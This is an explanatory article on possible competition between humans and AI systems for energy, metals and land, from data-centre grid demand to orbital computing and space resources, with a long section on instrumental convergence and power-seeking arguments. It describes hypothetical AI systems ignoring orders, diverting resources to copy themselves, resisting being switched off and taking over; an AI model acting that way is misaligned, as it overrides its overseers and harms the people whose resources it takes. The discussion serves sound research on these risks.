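# Competition for physical resources between humans and AI systems as computing and robotics expand into space

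## What humans and AI systems could compete for

Humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems could compete for the same energy, metals, land and water, with one side's use leaving less for the other. This already happens in a mild form. AI systems run in data centres, buildings full of computer chips that draw electricity from the same grids as homes and factories, and the systems' owners bid against everyone else for power, copper and cooling water. Firms now plan to move some of this computing into orbit, and some engineers hope robots will eventually build industry from lunar and asteroid material. That could take pressure off Earth, or it could give a fast-growing machine industry the means to overwhelm Earth. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on the quantities of resources involved and partly on who is competing with whom.

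### Rival resources and three kinds of contest

A resource is rival if one user's consumption leaves less of it for others. A kilowatt-hour that runs a chip cannot also heat a kitchen, and a tonne of copper in a transformer cannot also wire houses. Software is non-rival, because a million people can run copies of the same program without leaving less of it for anyone. Much of what AI systems produce, such as text, designs and proofs, is also non-rival, but the machines and power used to produce it are rival.

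Most disputes so far have been between people and other people who use AI. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) reports that in Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, the grid operator froze new data centre projects in 2022, except those that could generate their own power. It also describes disputes over scarce water in Arizona and Spain, and cites a forecast that data centres could use 2 per cent of the world's copper by 2030. In all these cases AI is a tool, and the people on each side can have a regulator or court settle their disputes.

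Households could also compete with AI-run production in ordinary markets. An automated factory that needs a site beside a substation might offer the landlord ten times what the present tenants pay. The tenants would leave, even though nobody had broken a law or threatened them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which a single company gains a monopoly on the best AI and then sets out to own more than half of the world's physical capital. The essay estimates the existing stock at about $400 trillion, too much for the company to buy half of it, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. The essay rates this outcome as plausible but unlikely, and focuses on the company's power over rivals and governments. Households would be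 affected through prices, because they would be buying land and electricity in the same markets as a vastly richer bidder.

The remaining contest is between humans and AI systems that plan toward goals their human principals did not intend or no longer control. In a hypothetical case, a utility on Earth puts an AI system in charge of a lunar plant that makes solar panels. After some years, the system ignores the order to ship the panels and uses them to power more copies of itself. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats world takeover by a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) as a separate danger from takeover by the people who control a very capable AI. The distinction is useful here too, because a dictator who uses obedient machines to seize every mine on the Moon is a person competing with other people.

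The same physical event can fall under any of these headings. Suppose a new gigawatt of generation goes to a data centre and a nearby town goes short. If the data centre's owners won a planning dispute, the town can appeal or vote. If AI-run firms outbid the town, the planning system has little to correct, and the remedies are taxes and changes in who owns shares in the firms. An AI system that diverted the power for its own purposes might not submit to either kind of remedy, and the outcome would then depend on what each side could offer the other or do to it.

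### The energy budget

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), of which fossil fuels provided 86 per cent. Humanity therefore uses energy at an average rate of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or a little more than two kilowatts for each of some eight billion people.

For sunlight the standard constants come from the International Astronomical Union, in the IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre facing it receives 1,361 watts. Earth blocks the light over a disc with its own radius, 6,378 kilometres, so the planet as a whole receives

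1,361 × π × (6.378 × 10⁶)² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts,

about nine thousand times what people use. Clouds and air reflect or absorb part of it before it reaches the ground, and what arrives there already grows the crops and drives the weather, so only a fraction is free for the taking.

The Sun's whole output is 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing the one by the other gives

1.74 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 3.828 × 10²⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

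Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology calculates the same fraction in *The Solar Constant*, using slightly older constants. The rest amounts to about twenty trillion times current human energy use. Apart from the small amounts that fall on other bodies, it passes into space, and at present people use it only to power spacecraft.

### The matter budget

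Matter is distributed very differently. The masses below come from NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet* and *Moon Fact Sheet*, except for the asteroid belt's. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva and Pitjev, 2018) calculates the belt's mass from its gravitational pull on planets and spacecraft, and gives 4.008 × 10⁻⁴ Earth masses. Escape velocity is the speed an object needs to leave a body for good.

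| Body | Mass (kg) | Share of Earth's mass | Escape velocity (km/s) | Plentiful | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.04% | very low for most bodies | iron, nickel and platinum metals in some; water in others | aluminium, titanium |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 1.2% | 2.4 | oxygen, silicon, aluminium; iron and titanium in places | hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.5% | 4.3 | magnesium silicates, sulphur, sodium; iron in the core | iron at the surface; hydrogen outside the polar craters |
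| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 11.2 | nearly everything, often in concentrated ores | uncommitted supply, since people and other life already use much of it |

Earth holds about half of all the solid matter in the inner solar system, almost as much as Venus, Mars, Mercury, the Moon and the asteroid belt combined. It has nearly fifteen times the mass of Mercury, the Moon and the belt together. The belt, the favourite example of mineral wealth in space, has only about a thirtieth of the Moon's mass. Ignoring Earth would therefore mean giving up the region's largest single store of rock and metal, though almost none of its sunlight. Removing Earth's material would take a lot of energy, however. The minimum energy needed to lift a kilogram clear of a body grows with the square of the escape velocity, so leaving Earth takes about 22 times as much as leaving the Moon.

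The Moon has the bulk ingredients of solar panels and their frames, but it is poor in volatiles, the light elements and compounds that boil off easily. *Lunar Resources* (Crawford, 2014), a review of what the Apollo samples and later orbiters revealed, reports that lunar material is about 20 per cent silicon by weight, that the soil of the bright highlands is 10 to 18 per cent aluminium, and that the dark basalt plains contain 14 to 17 per cent iron. A cubic metre of lunar soil contains on average 76 grams of hydrogen, 206 of carbon and 135 of nitrogen. There is ice in permanently shadowed craters near the poles. If all of them held as much as the one that a NASA probe struck in 2009, their top metre would contain about 2.9 billion tonnes of water, but nobody knows whether they do.

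Asteroids complement the Moon in some respects. Metallic asteroids offer iron, nickel and the platinum metals, and some carbon-rich ones should be about a fifth water, but asteroids contain far less aluminium and titanium than lunar rock does. Mercury has the largest iron core relative to its size of any rocky planet, but reaching most of that iron would require digging through the mantle. *The Chemical Composition of Mercury* (Nittler, Chabot and colleagues, 2017) describes a surface with plenty of sulphur, sodium and potassium, very little iron, and hydrogen only in shadowed polar craters. *Mercury Lander* (2021), a mission study, puts surface iron at less than 1 to 2 per cent and carbon at up to 5 per cent.

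### Why abundance is not access

None of this material is a resource until someone can reach it, process it and keep other claimants off by law or by force. Mining firms similarly use the word "ore" only for rock that can be mined at a profit. *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (Elvis, 2013) applies this distinction to near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to Earth. It multiplies four probabilities set out in *How Many Assay Probes to Find One Ore-bearing Asteroid?* (2013): that current rockets can reach the asteroid, that it is of a promising type, that extraction is technically feasible, and that the asteroid is rich in the substance sought. Of roughly 20,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 100 metres across, about ten meet all four conditions for platinum metals and about 18 for water.

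That limit depends mostly on rockets. Elvis allowed the spacecraft a total change of speed of 4.5 kilometres per second. Raising this to 5.7 would increase the number of platinum-bearing candidates tenfold, which is why he calls the estimates highly imprecise. *How Many Hydrated NEOs Are There?* (2018) estimates that about 700 of the known asteroids, give or take 350, probably contain water-bearing minerals and are easier to reach than the surface of the Moon. Only five or six remain with a limit of 5.1 kilometres per second and a minimum size of about 100 metres. Better engines could therefore increase the number of usable asteroids from a handful to hundreds.

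Processing is the harder step for many materials. To drive most of the trapped gases out of a cubic metre of lunar soil, a machine must heat it by about 720 °C. Crawford estimates that this takes about 10⁹ joules, roughly what a square metre facing the Sun receives in nine days, and it yields only small amounts of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. Published schemes for making oxygen from lunar rock would in theory need two to four megawatt-years per thousand tonnes, but small experiments needed about a hundred times more. Silicon is found everywhere on the Moon, but Crawford expects it to be hard to purify there to the level that chips require. For computing, chip factories are scarcer than silicon. Van de Graaf notes that on Earth, the specialised chips for training the best AI systems come almost exclusively from one firm's factories in Taiwan.

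All of these studies assume present-day engineering, and Elvis also assumes a human customer who pays a market price. For a self-replicating industry, a mine would instead be worth running if it returned more equipment and energy than it used up. Such an industry is a set of machines that can together build copies of all or nearly all of their own parts from raw material and energy. Its doubling time is how long its stock of machines, energy capture or output takes to double. For comparison, world energy supply would double in about 41 years at its 2025 growth rate of 1.7 per cent.

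In the literature, such growth usually ends in a Dyson swarm, a large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much or all of its light. Collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to cover about 4.2 × 10²² square metres to catch all of it. At one kilogram per square metre (a round number for illustration, not a design), they would have about an eighth of Mercury's mass and about seventeen times the asteroid belt's. On that assumption, the inner solar system has enough material for the whole swarm without using Earth's. A complete swarm that close to the Sun would also block Earth's sunlight unless its builders left a gap.

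### Two opposing expectations

Figures like these have long encouraged the view that space is so large that nobody need fight over it, but that view assumes its resources will become accessible before a conflict begins. Crawford's review opens with the idea, which he traces through three decades of earlier writing, that spaceflight could in principle give a closed planetary economy access to practically unlimited energy and raw material. If humans and AI systems could each have a billion times the energy that humanity uses now, neither would seem to have much to gain from a war over one planet's share. However, Crawford could not identify any single lunar resource valuable enough to support an extraction industry on its own, and he expects access to grow gradually. Meanwhile, humans and AI systems would still be sharing Earth's grids and mines.

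The opposite expectation is that whoever grows fastest takes everything, including Earth. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that a country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms could use it to seize the solar system's unclaimed energy, and would then control more than 99.9 per cent of all resources, a lead its rivals could hardly undo. The same reasoning would apply to a company or to an AI system with its own goals. Forethought calls the essay speculative and leaves open its main question, whether a party with 60 per cent of the world economy would end up with 60 per cent of space or nearly all of it. The argument also assumes that raw materials do not run short during this growth. It does not show that the winner would take Earth too, since a party that already held the Sun's output would need some further reason to do so, perhaps a use for Earth's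 metal or a fear of the people still living there.

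## Why an AI system might seek resources, and when it would stop

According to the best-known argument about AI motives, almost any goal would give an AI system a reason to want Earth's resources, because more energy and matter would help with nearly everything it might try to do.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, without implying any urge or feeling. He argued that one such drive is to acquire resources, because most goals take energy, matter or computing to pursue, and having more of these usually allows a better result. A system that plans well would work this out and acquire more, unless something in its goals or situation made that a bad plan.

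*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Extra computing power would improve its play, and so would money for chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Omohundro adds that a system does better to acquire resources early, since it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. He also says it would have a motive to explore space, where most resources are. He lists trade, theft and murder as ways of getting resources that others already hold.

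Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form in work published in 2012 and 2014. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not determine goals, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's example of an AI system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Such a system would often have a reason to gather unlimited physical resources and remove potential threats, and humans could count as both resources and threats.

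The argument is mainly about AI systems with their own goals. When a firm tells an obedient system to maximise output, the demand for resources comes from the firm.

### A formal version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They were answering, among others, people who had suggested that a powerful AI system would simply leave humans alone. Their universe has n regions. Region i is in some state sᵢ, and at each step the agent takes an action in every region. It also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. A unit sent to one region is not available to another in the same step, so these are rival resources. Some actions require resources, and actions can use resources up or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its success is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

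U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes U largest. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

The result depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a series of actions in one region that may need some resources to get going but returns all of them and produces something extra, as a solar panel eventually repays the energy spent on making it. Let h be the region where humans live. Let u be the most value the agent can achieve in all the other regions without taking anything from h. Let v be the value it can achieve there with the proceeds of a cheap lunch in h, run on resources that the rest of the plan leaves spare. If the agent is indifferent to h and v is greater than u, every optimal plan takes resources from h. If it cares about h to some extent, let Δ be the difference in value between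 the best and the worst state of h by the agent's own standard. Every optimal plan still takes from h whenever

v − u > Δ.

An agent may therefore take resources that people use, even without hostility toward them, if it values what it can do with those resources more than it values leaving the region alone. However, the theorem guarantees only that the agent takes some of the resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world in which every extra unit is useful to show an agent taking everything in a region.

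That toy world can be reduced to two regions of four bits each. Region A is the agent's workshop, and region H is where people live. The agent can burn any bit to get one unit of energy, which leaves the bit permanently spent (X), and it can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It gains one point for each 1 in A at the end and w points for each 1 in H. At the start, A reads 0 0 0 0 and H reads 1 0 1 0, a pattern the people there happen to like.

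If the agent stays out of H, it must burn two bits of A to set the other two, so it scores 2 in A. If it burns all four bits of H instead, it can set all four bits of A and scores 4. So u is 2, v is 4 and Δ is 4w, and the theorem applies whenever w is below ½. The best plan for each range of w is as follows.

| Weight on H (w) | Final state of A | Final state of H | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
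| below ½ | 1 1 1 1 | X X X X | 4 |
| between ½ and 1 | 1 1 1 X | 1 X 1 X | 3 + 2w |
| above 1 | 1 X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 1 + 4w |

The people's pattern is lost in every row. An agent that cares a little about H burns only the bits it has no use for, and one that cares a lot spends its own workshop to rewrite H as it prefers. An agent's concern for the region helps the people there only if it cares about the same things in the region that they do.

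The agent would leave H alone if the example changed in any of three ways. The people could defend their bits so well that burning one took more energy than it released. The agent's goal could give enough weight to the pattern itself. Or all four bits of A could already read 1, so the agent would have no use for more energy. Then u equals v, and an agent indifferent to H would gain nothing by taking from people, so even a slight drawback to taking would be enough for it to leave them alone.

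The model makes strong assumptions. Its agent knows the consequences of every plan and finds the best one, which no real system can do. Only the final state counts, so the agent places no value on getting results sooner. Values add up region by region, which rules out goals such as keeping two regions in balance. People appear only as part of how a region responds, so they cannot bargain or form alliances unless someone writes that into the rules. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the first and last of these limits, and they say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's claim obvious. The model is most useful for showing that anyone who expects AI systems to leave people's resources alone must argue that v − u is small, that Δ is large, or that taking the resources would use up more than it gained. It does not settle whether any of these is true for Earth.

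### Objections to the argument

Gallow's main objection is that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one because the attempt would take time and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way and build up an energy supply. To test the thesis more generally, he supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In any single choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one involves acquiring resources.

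He does find three biases in an agent whose desires are chosen at random. The agent leans toward options that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. None of these is a bias toward resources. The third does not even guarantee self-preservation. The agent will tend to play Russian roulette if surviving a round leads to further choices and declining to play ends the game.

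Gallow's result for single choices is of limited relevance here, because energy and metal matter through what they allow later. The bias toward options that allow further choices is more relevant. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a reply to Gallow and to earlier work by the philosopher David Thorstad, develops this idea with decision trees. In the sense he uses for resources, one position gives more power than another if its range of prospects includes all of the other's and extends further in every direction. An agent with random goals will almost certainly prefer the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing roughly fit this description, though he grants that this takes considerable idealisation.

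He also proves a limit on the argument. Most real choices gain some possibilities by giving up others, and no single measure of power can predict how agents with unknown goals will make them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one outcome's chance to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that is content with every outcome except one takes the first option and is certain to be satisfied. An agent that wants exactly one of the ten takes the second, because the first would give it a chance of only 11 per cent. So "AI systems seek power" is a poor guide to ordinary trade-offs, such as an AI system's choice between two electricity contracts on Earth. It becomes a better guide as a system gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes,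 because no goal is served better by having less. A system with a realistic chance of controlling most of the solar system's energy is much closer to absolute power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful and asks how far agents would go to get it. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third supports a forecast of catastrophe, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first two. He says money would help him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system could also be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it valued green tea slightly too much.

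In the region model's terms, Thorstad is saying that Δ may be large. The dispute is then about how AI systems come to care about people, which mathematics alone cannot settle. As some evidence, Thorstad reports that when he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the problem, but it is weaker evidence of how a system would act over many steps with real equipment when nobody has asked it the moral question. Defenders of the argument have to explain why training would fail so badly. Thorstad finds that the standard examples of learned goals going wrong come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests.

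Thorstad also criticizes a different formal result, from Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They count the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world, and show that under most shufflings the agent does better to keep its options open than to be switched off. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not the shuffled ones. He then imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now enter the network. If that seems absurd, the count depends too heavily on how the world is divided into states. The objection weakens arguments that rest on counting goals, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares take one goal at a time and ask what serves it best.

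Another criticism concerns the wording of the thesis. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the argument. The choice of account matters for resources because, if anything that raises the probability of success even slightly promotes a goal, then nearly every kilowatt-hour promotes nearly every goal, but usually by too little to be worth a dispute.

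### What would make an appetite stop

The first two steps of Omohundro's argument don't establish how much each extra unit of resources improves an outcome. A goal is satiable if more resources would add nothing beyond some finite amount, and insatiable if more always helps. Making ten thousand solar panels looks like a satiable goal, while making as many as possible is insatiable.

Between these extremes, three features of a goal can make an AI system less inclined to seek more resources: diminishing returns, impatience and aversion to risk. To illustrate their effect, suppose an AI system has a secure supply of 100 units of energy, enough for its present work, and could try to seize people's supply as well. Success would leave it with 1,000 units and failure with 1. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which the attempt would be worth making.

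| How the system values R units | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| In proportion to R | 10% |
| Diminishing returns: each tenfold increase is worth the same (log R) | 67% |
| Strong aversion to risk: losses near zero count enormously (−1/R) | 99% |
| In proportion to R, but discounted by 5% a year, with the result 50 years away | never worth it |
| Satiable: nothing beyond 100 units adds value | never worth it |

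If the value a system gets from resources rises in proportion to the amount it has, it will accept gambles with a small chance of success, because one tenfold gain makes up for nine losses. Diminishing returns make it much more cautious. In standard decision theory, risk aversion is a stronger form of diminishing returns, since someone who benefits less from each extra unit also loses more from a bad result than they gain from an equally large good one. Discounting reduces the value of gains that arrive later. At 5 per cent a year, 1,000 units in fifty years are worth about 87 today, less than the 100 the system already has.

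Diminishing returns, impatience, aversion to risk and modest goals can each fail to limit what an AI system takes. A system with diminishing returns still prefers more to less, so it will take whatever it can get easily and safely. An impatient system has little interest in a solar farm that will be ready in fifty years, but for the same reason it has a strong interest in the power stations that people are running now. A risk-averse system avoids conflict only while that is the safer option. If it expects its operators to switch it off next year, leaving them in control is the riskier choice. Even if a system is content with 100 units of resources, a million copies of it would together require 100 million.

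Even a finite task can lead to open-ended demand for resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume Earth to build supercomputers that improve its chances of finding a proof. A system told to make ten thousand panels might keep building instruments to recount them, because it could never be certain of the number. Each recount would add less certainty than the one before, so a modest cost should eventually stop it, but there may be no such cost if energy and materials are nearly free.

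One proposed remedy, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, is to build systems that satisfice, meaning that they accept any plan that clears a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be enough, because building a second, unrestrained system to do the job is also a plan that clears the threshold. Omohundro recommends giving AI systems cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, much as societies restrain people without a conscience. In the region model, cooperative goals of the right kind raise Δ, and enforcement increases what a system loses by taking resources.

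### How language-model agents have used a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also tested how existing AI systems behave when they share a limited supply. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents run by language models share a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. The fishery is a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk to one another, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit. Starting from a full lake, the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or ten tonnes each, but the stock collapses if they regularly take more. All but the most powerful models failed to reach a sustainable balance, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. The groups did better when the researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted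 as they did.

Later work gives mixed evidence on whether better models share better. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the main GovSim experiments and found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to reward or punish one another. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often cooperated poorly, while some conventional models kept cooperation high.

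A fishery can collapse through poor foresight as well as greed. Piatti and colleagues trace most of the failures to agents that could not work out how their catches would affect the group in the long term. The experimenters also supplied the goal, and an agent could not use its fish to build more boats or more copies of itself, so nothing in the game rewarded unlimited growth. Such games are informative about AI systems as tools, for instance about whether purchasing agents working for different firms would exhaust a shared aquifer. They provide little evidence about a later system with its own goals, which might fully understand the effects of its catch and still take all the fish because it had a use for them.

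### The condition for competition

An AI system with its own goals would therefore compete with humans only if those goals called for more resources than it could get without taking from people, and if the extra resources were worth more to it than what it would lose or risk by taking them. A system whose goals could be fully met with limited resources would not compete if it had access to enough unclaimed sunlight, but one whose goals could always use more could compete however much it already had. The supply within reach matters as much as the goal, because a system that needed only a few gigawatts would still compete with people if the only power it could reach was already on their grid.

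## Electricity demand on Earth and the plans for computing in orbit

For now, the contest over electricity is between people, who settle it in power markets and in applications for grid connections and planning permission.

### A shortage of connections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17 per cent, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. These totals are equivalent to an average power use of 55 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030.

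These totals cover every kind of data centre. Electricity use in centres built for AI grew by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, even though the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. AI has quickly gained users, and newer uses such as video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text reply.

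Supplying data centres with three per cent of the world's electricity would be manageable if they were spread evenly, but they cluster, and the new ones are very large. According to the IEA (2025), a big centre operating today uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, the largest under construction would use as much as 2 million, and the largest announced would use as much as 5 million. In the UK, developers have proposed 140 centres that could together need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many such projects will never open, but grid operators still have to decide which ones to plan for.

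Some developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plant may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, these centres must install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need to meet their demand. Their developers also have to wait for gas turbines, because orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025 and the utilities that serve households buy turbines too.

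The evidence on water and minerals is weaker. The water disputes Van de Graaf describes are local, and data centres would be fairly small buyers of copper under the forecast he cites.

### Price effects in one grid

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale power market for 13 US states and the District of Columbia. An independent monitor publishes detailed accounts of its prices. PJM buys energy hour by hour. It also holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available when demand peaks. Utilities pass both costs on to their customers.

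Wholesale power in the PJM region cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (2026). The capacity portion rose from $6.39 to $19.61, accounting for about a third of the increase. The market monitor estimates that existing and forecast data centres added $10.48 through the capacity market, or 9 per cent of the wholesale price, as Utility Dive (2026) reports. If a utility passed this on evenly, a home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 more each month. Actual bills differ by state and utility, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland* (2026). The estimate excludes any effect data centres have on energy prices and transmission costs, so the full effect could be larger.

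Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of those from the last four auctions. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for centres not yet built. The charges depend on forecasts of demand that could prove too high, since developers often ask for larger connections than they first use.

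The shortage persists because new supply is slow to arrive. PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator. The study finds that constraints outside the market stop new plants from coming online fast enough. In the meantime, extra demand mostly raises what existing plants earn.

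A new data centre can also lower prices. The IEA argues that in a system with spare capacity, more demand spreads the fixed costs of plants and wires over more sales. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 TWh, at an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that buys another 1 TWh from plants that would otherwise stand idle lowers the average to about 9.1 cents, if fuel is ignored. If the grid has to spend $200 million a year on new plants to serve it, the average rises to 10.9 cents. PJM needs new plants, as in the second case, so the IEA's argument is compatible with the monitor's figures. Policy also affects who pays. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centres out of the ordinary capacity market and buy capacity for them in a separate auction.

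### The case for orbit

An orbital data centre is computing hardware on satellites, powered by their own solar panels. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, Project Suncatcher. Its satellites would use a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which follows the line between day and night. The orbit's plane rotates once a year to stay aligned with that line, so the satellites would be in sunlight nearly all the time. A panel there can receive up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes. Older plans for solar power in space required sending the power to Earth, but an orbital data centre uses the power on board and sends down only data.

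Firms also want to avoid the delays of building data centres on the ground. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the US communications regulator, SpaceX claims that it can add computing capacity in orbit faster than anyone can on Earth, with less disruption to land. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, points out that space has no neighbouring landowners to object to construction, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026).

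SpaceX's first design, AI1, would produce 150 kilowatts (kW) at peak and 120 kW on average (Kenney, 2026, *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*). That is about enough to power one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the announced 250 watts per square metre, the solar array would cover 600 square metres. The satellite would be 20 metres tall and 70 metres across (TechSpot, 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*).

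### Launch cost

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the price of launching a kilowatt of solar power with the price of buying a kilowatt on the ground. The launch cost per kilowatt per year is

(price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt) ÷ years of service.

The table gives their results for three existing satellites, each with a five-year life. The last row applies the same formula to AI1, using its announced 70 kW per ton and an assumed five-year life.

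| Satellite | Mass per kW | At $3,600 per kg (today) | At $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb | 188 kg | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 kg | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| Starlink v2 mini | 21 kg | $14,700 | $810 |
| AI1 | 14 kg | $10,300 | $570 |

US data centres spend $570 to $3,000 a year on electricity for each kilowatt of computing. At today's launch price, launching even a light design like AI1 costs several times what a ground operator pays for power. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the two costs would be similar, which is why Google treats that price as the threshold.

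Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. When its Falcon Heavy rocket appeared, the price was $1,800 per kilogram and the total was 400 tonnes. At the same rate of decline, reaching $200 would take almost ten more doublings, to about 370,000 tonnes. Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, could launch that much in ten years with roughly 180 flights a year at 200 tonnes each. If SpaceX launched 72 per cent less, the price would still fall to about $300. As a check, the researchers estimate SpaceX's own costs from Starship's planned specifications. They get about $460 per kilogram if no parts are reused, $60 if each part flies ten times and $15 if each flies a hundred times.

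The first method applies a trend from fewer than a hundred launches to a different rocket, and the second depends on reuse that SpaceX has not yet achieved. Both methods also cover only launch costs. The $200 threshold excludes the cost of the satellite, just as the ground figure excludes the cost of the building, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that theirs is not a full economic study. A firm could therefore reach $200 per kilogram and still find computing in orbit more expensive than on the ground.

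Independent assessments are more cautious but less precise. The US Government Accountability Office's *Data Centers in Space* (2026) lists economic viability among the open problems and gives no total cost. Jeff Bezos, founder of SpaceX's competitor Blue Origin, expects that orbital data centres could take up to 20 years to become cheaper than those on the ground, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026). His estimate is closer to Google's forecast than it appears, because Google's date is for cheap launch and his is for a cheaper data centre overall. Musk expects a much earlier date, but SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public when it presented AI1. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) argues that investors priced in the idea before anyone had shown that it works.

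### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry the heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates

P = ε σ A T⁴,

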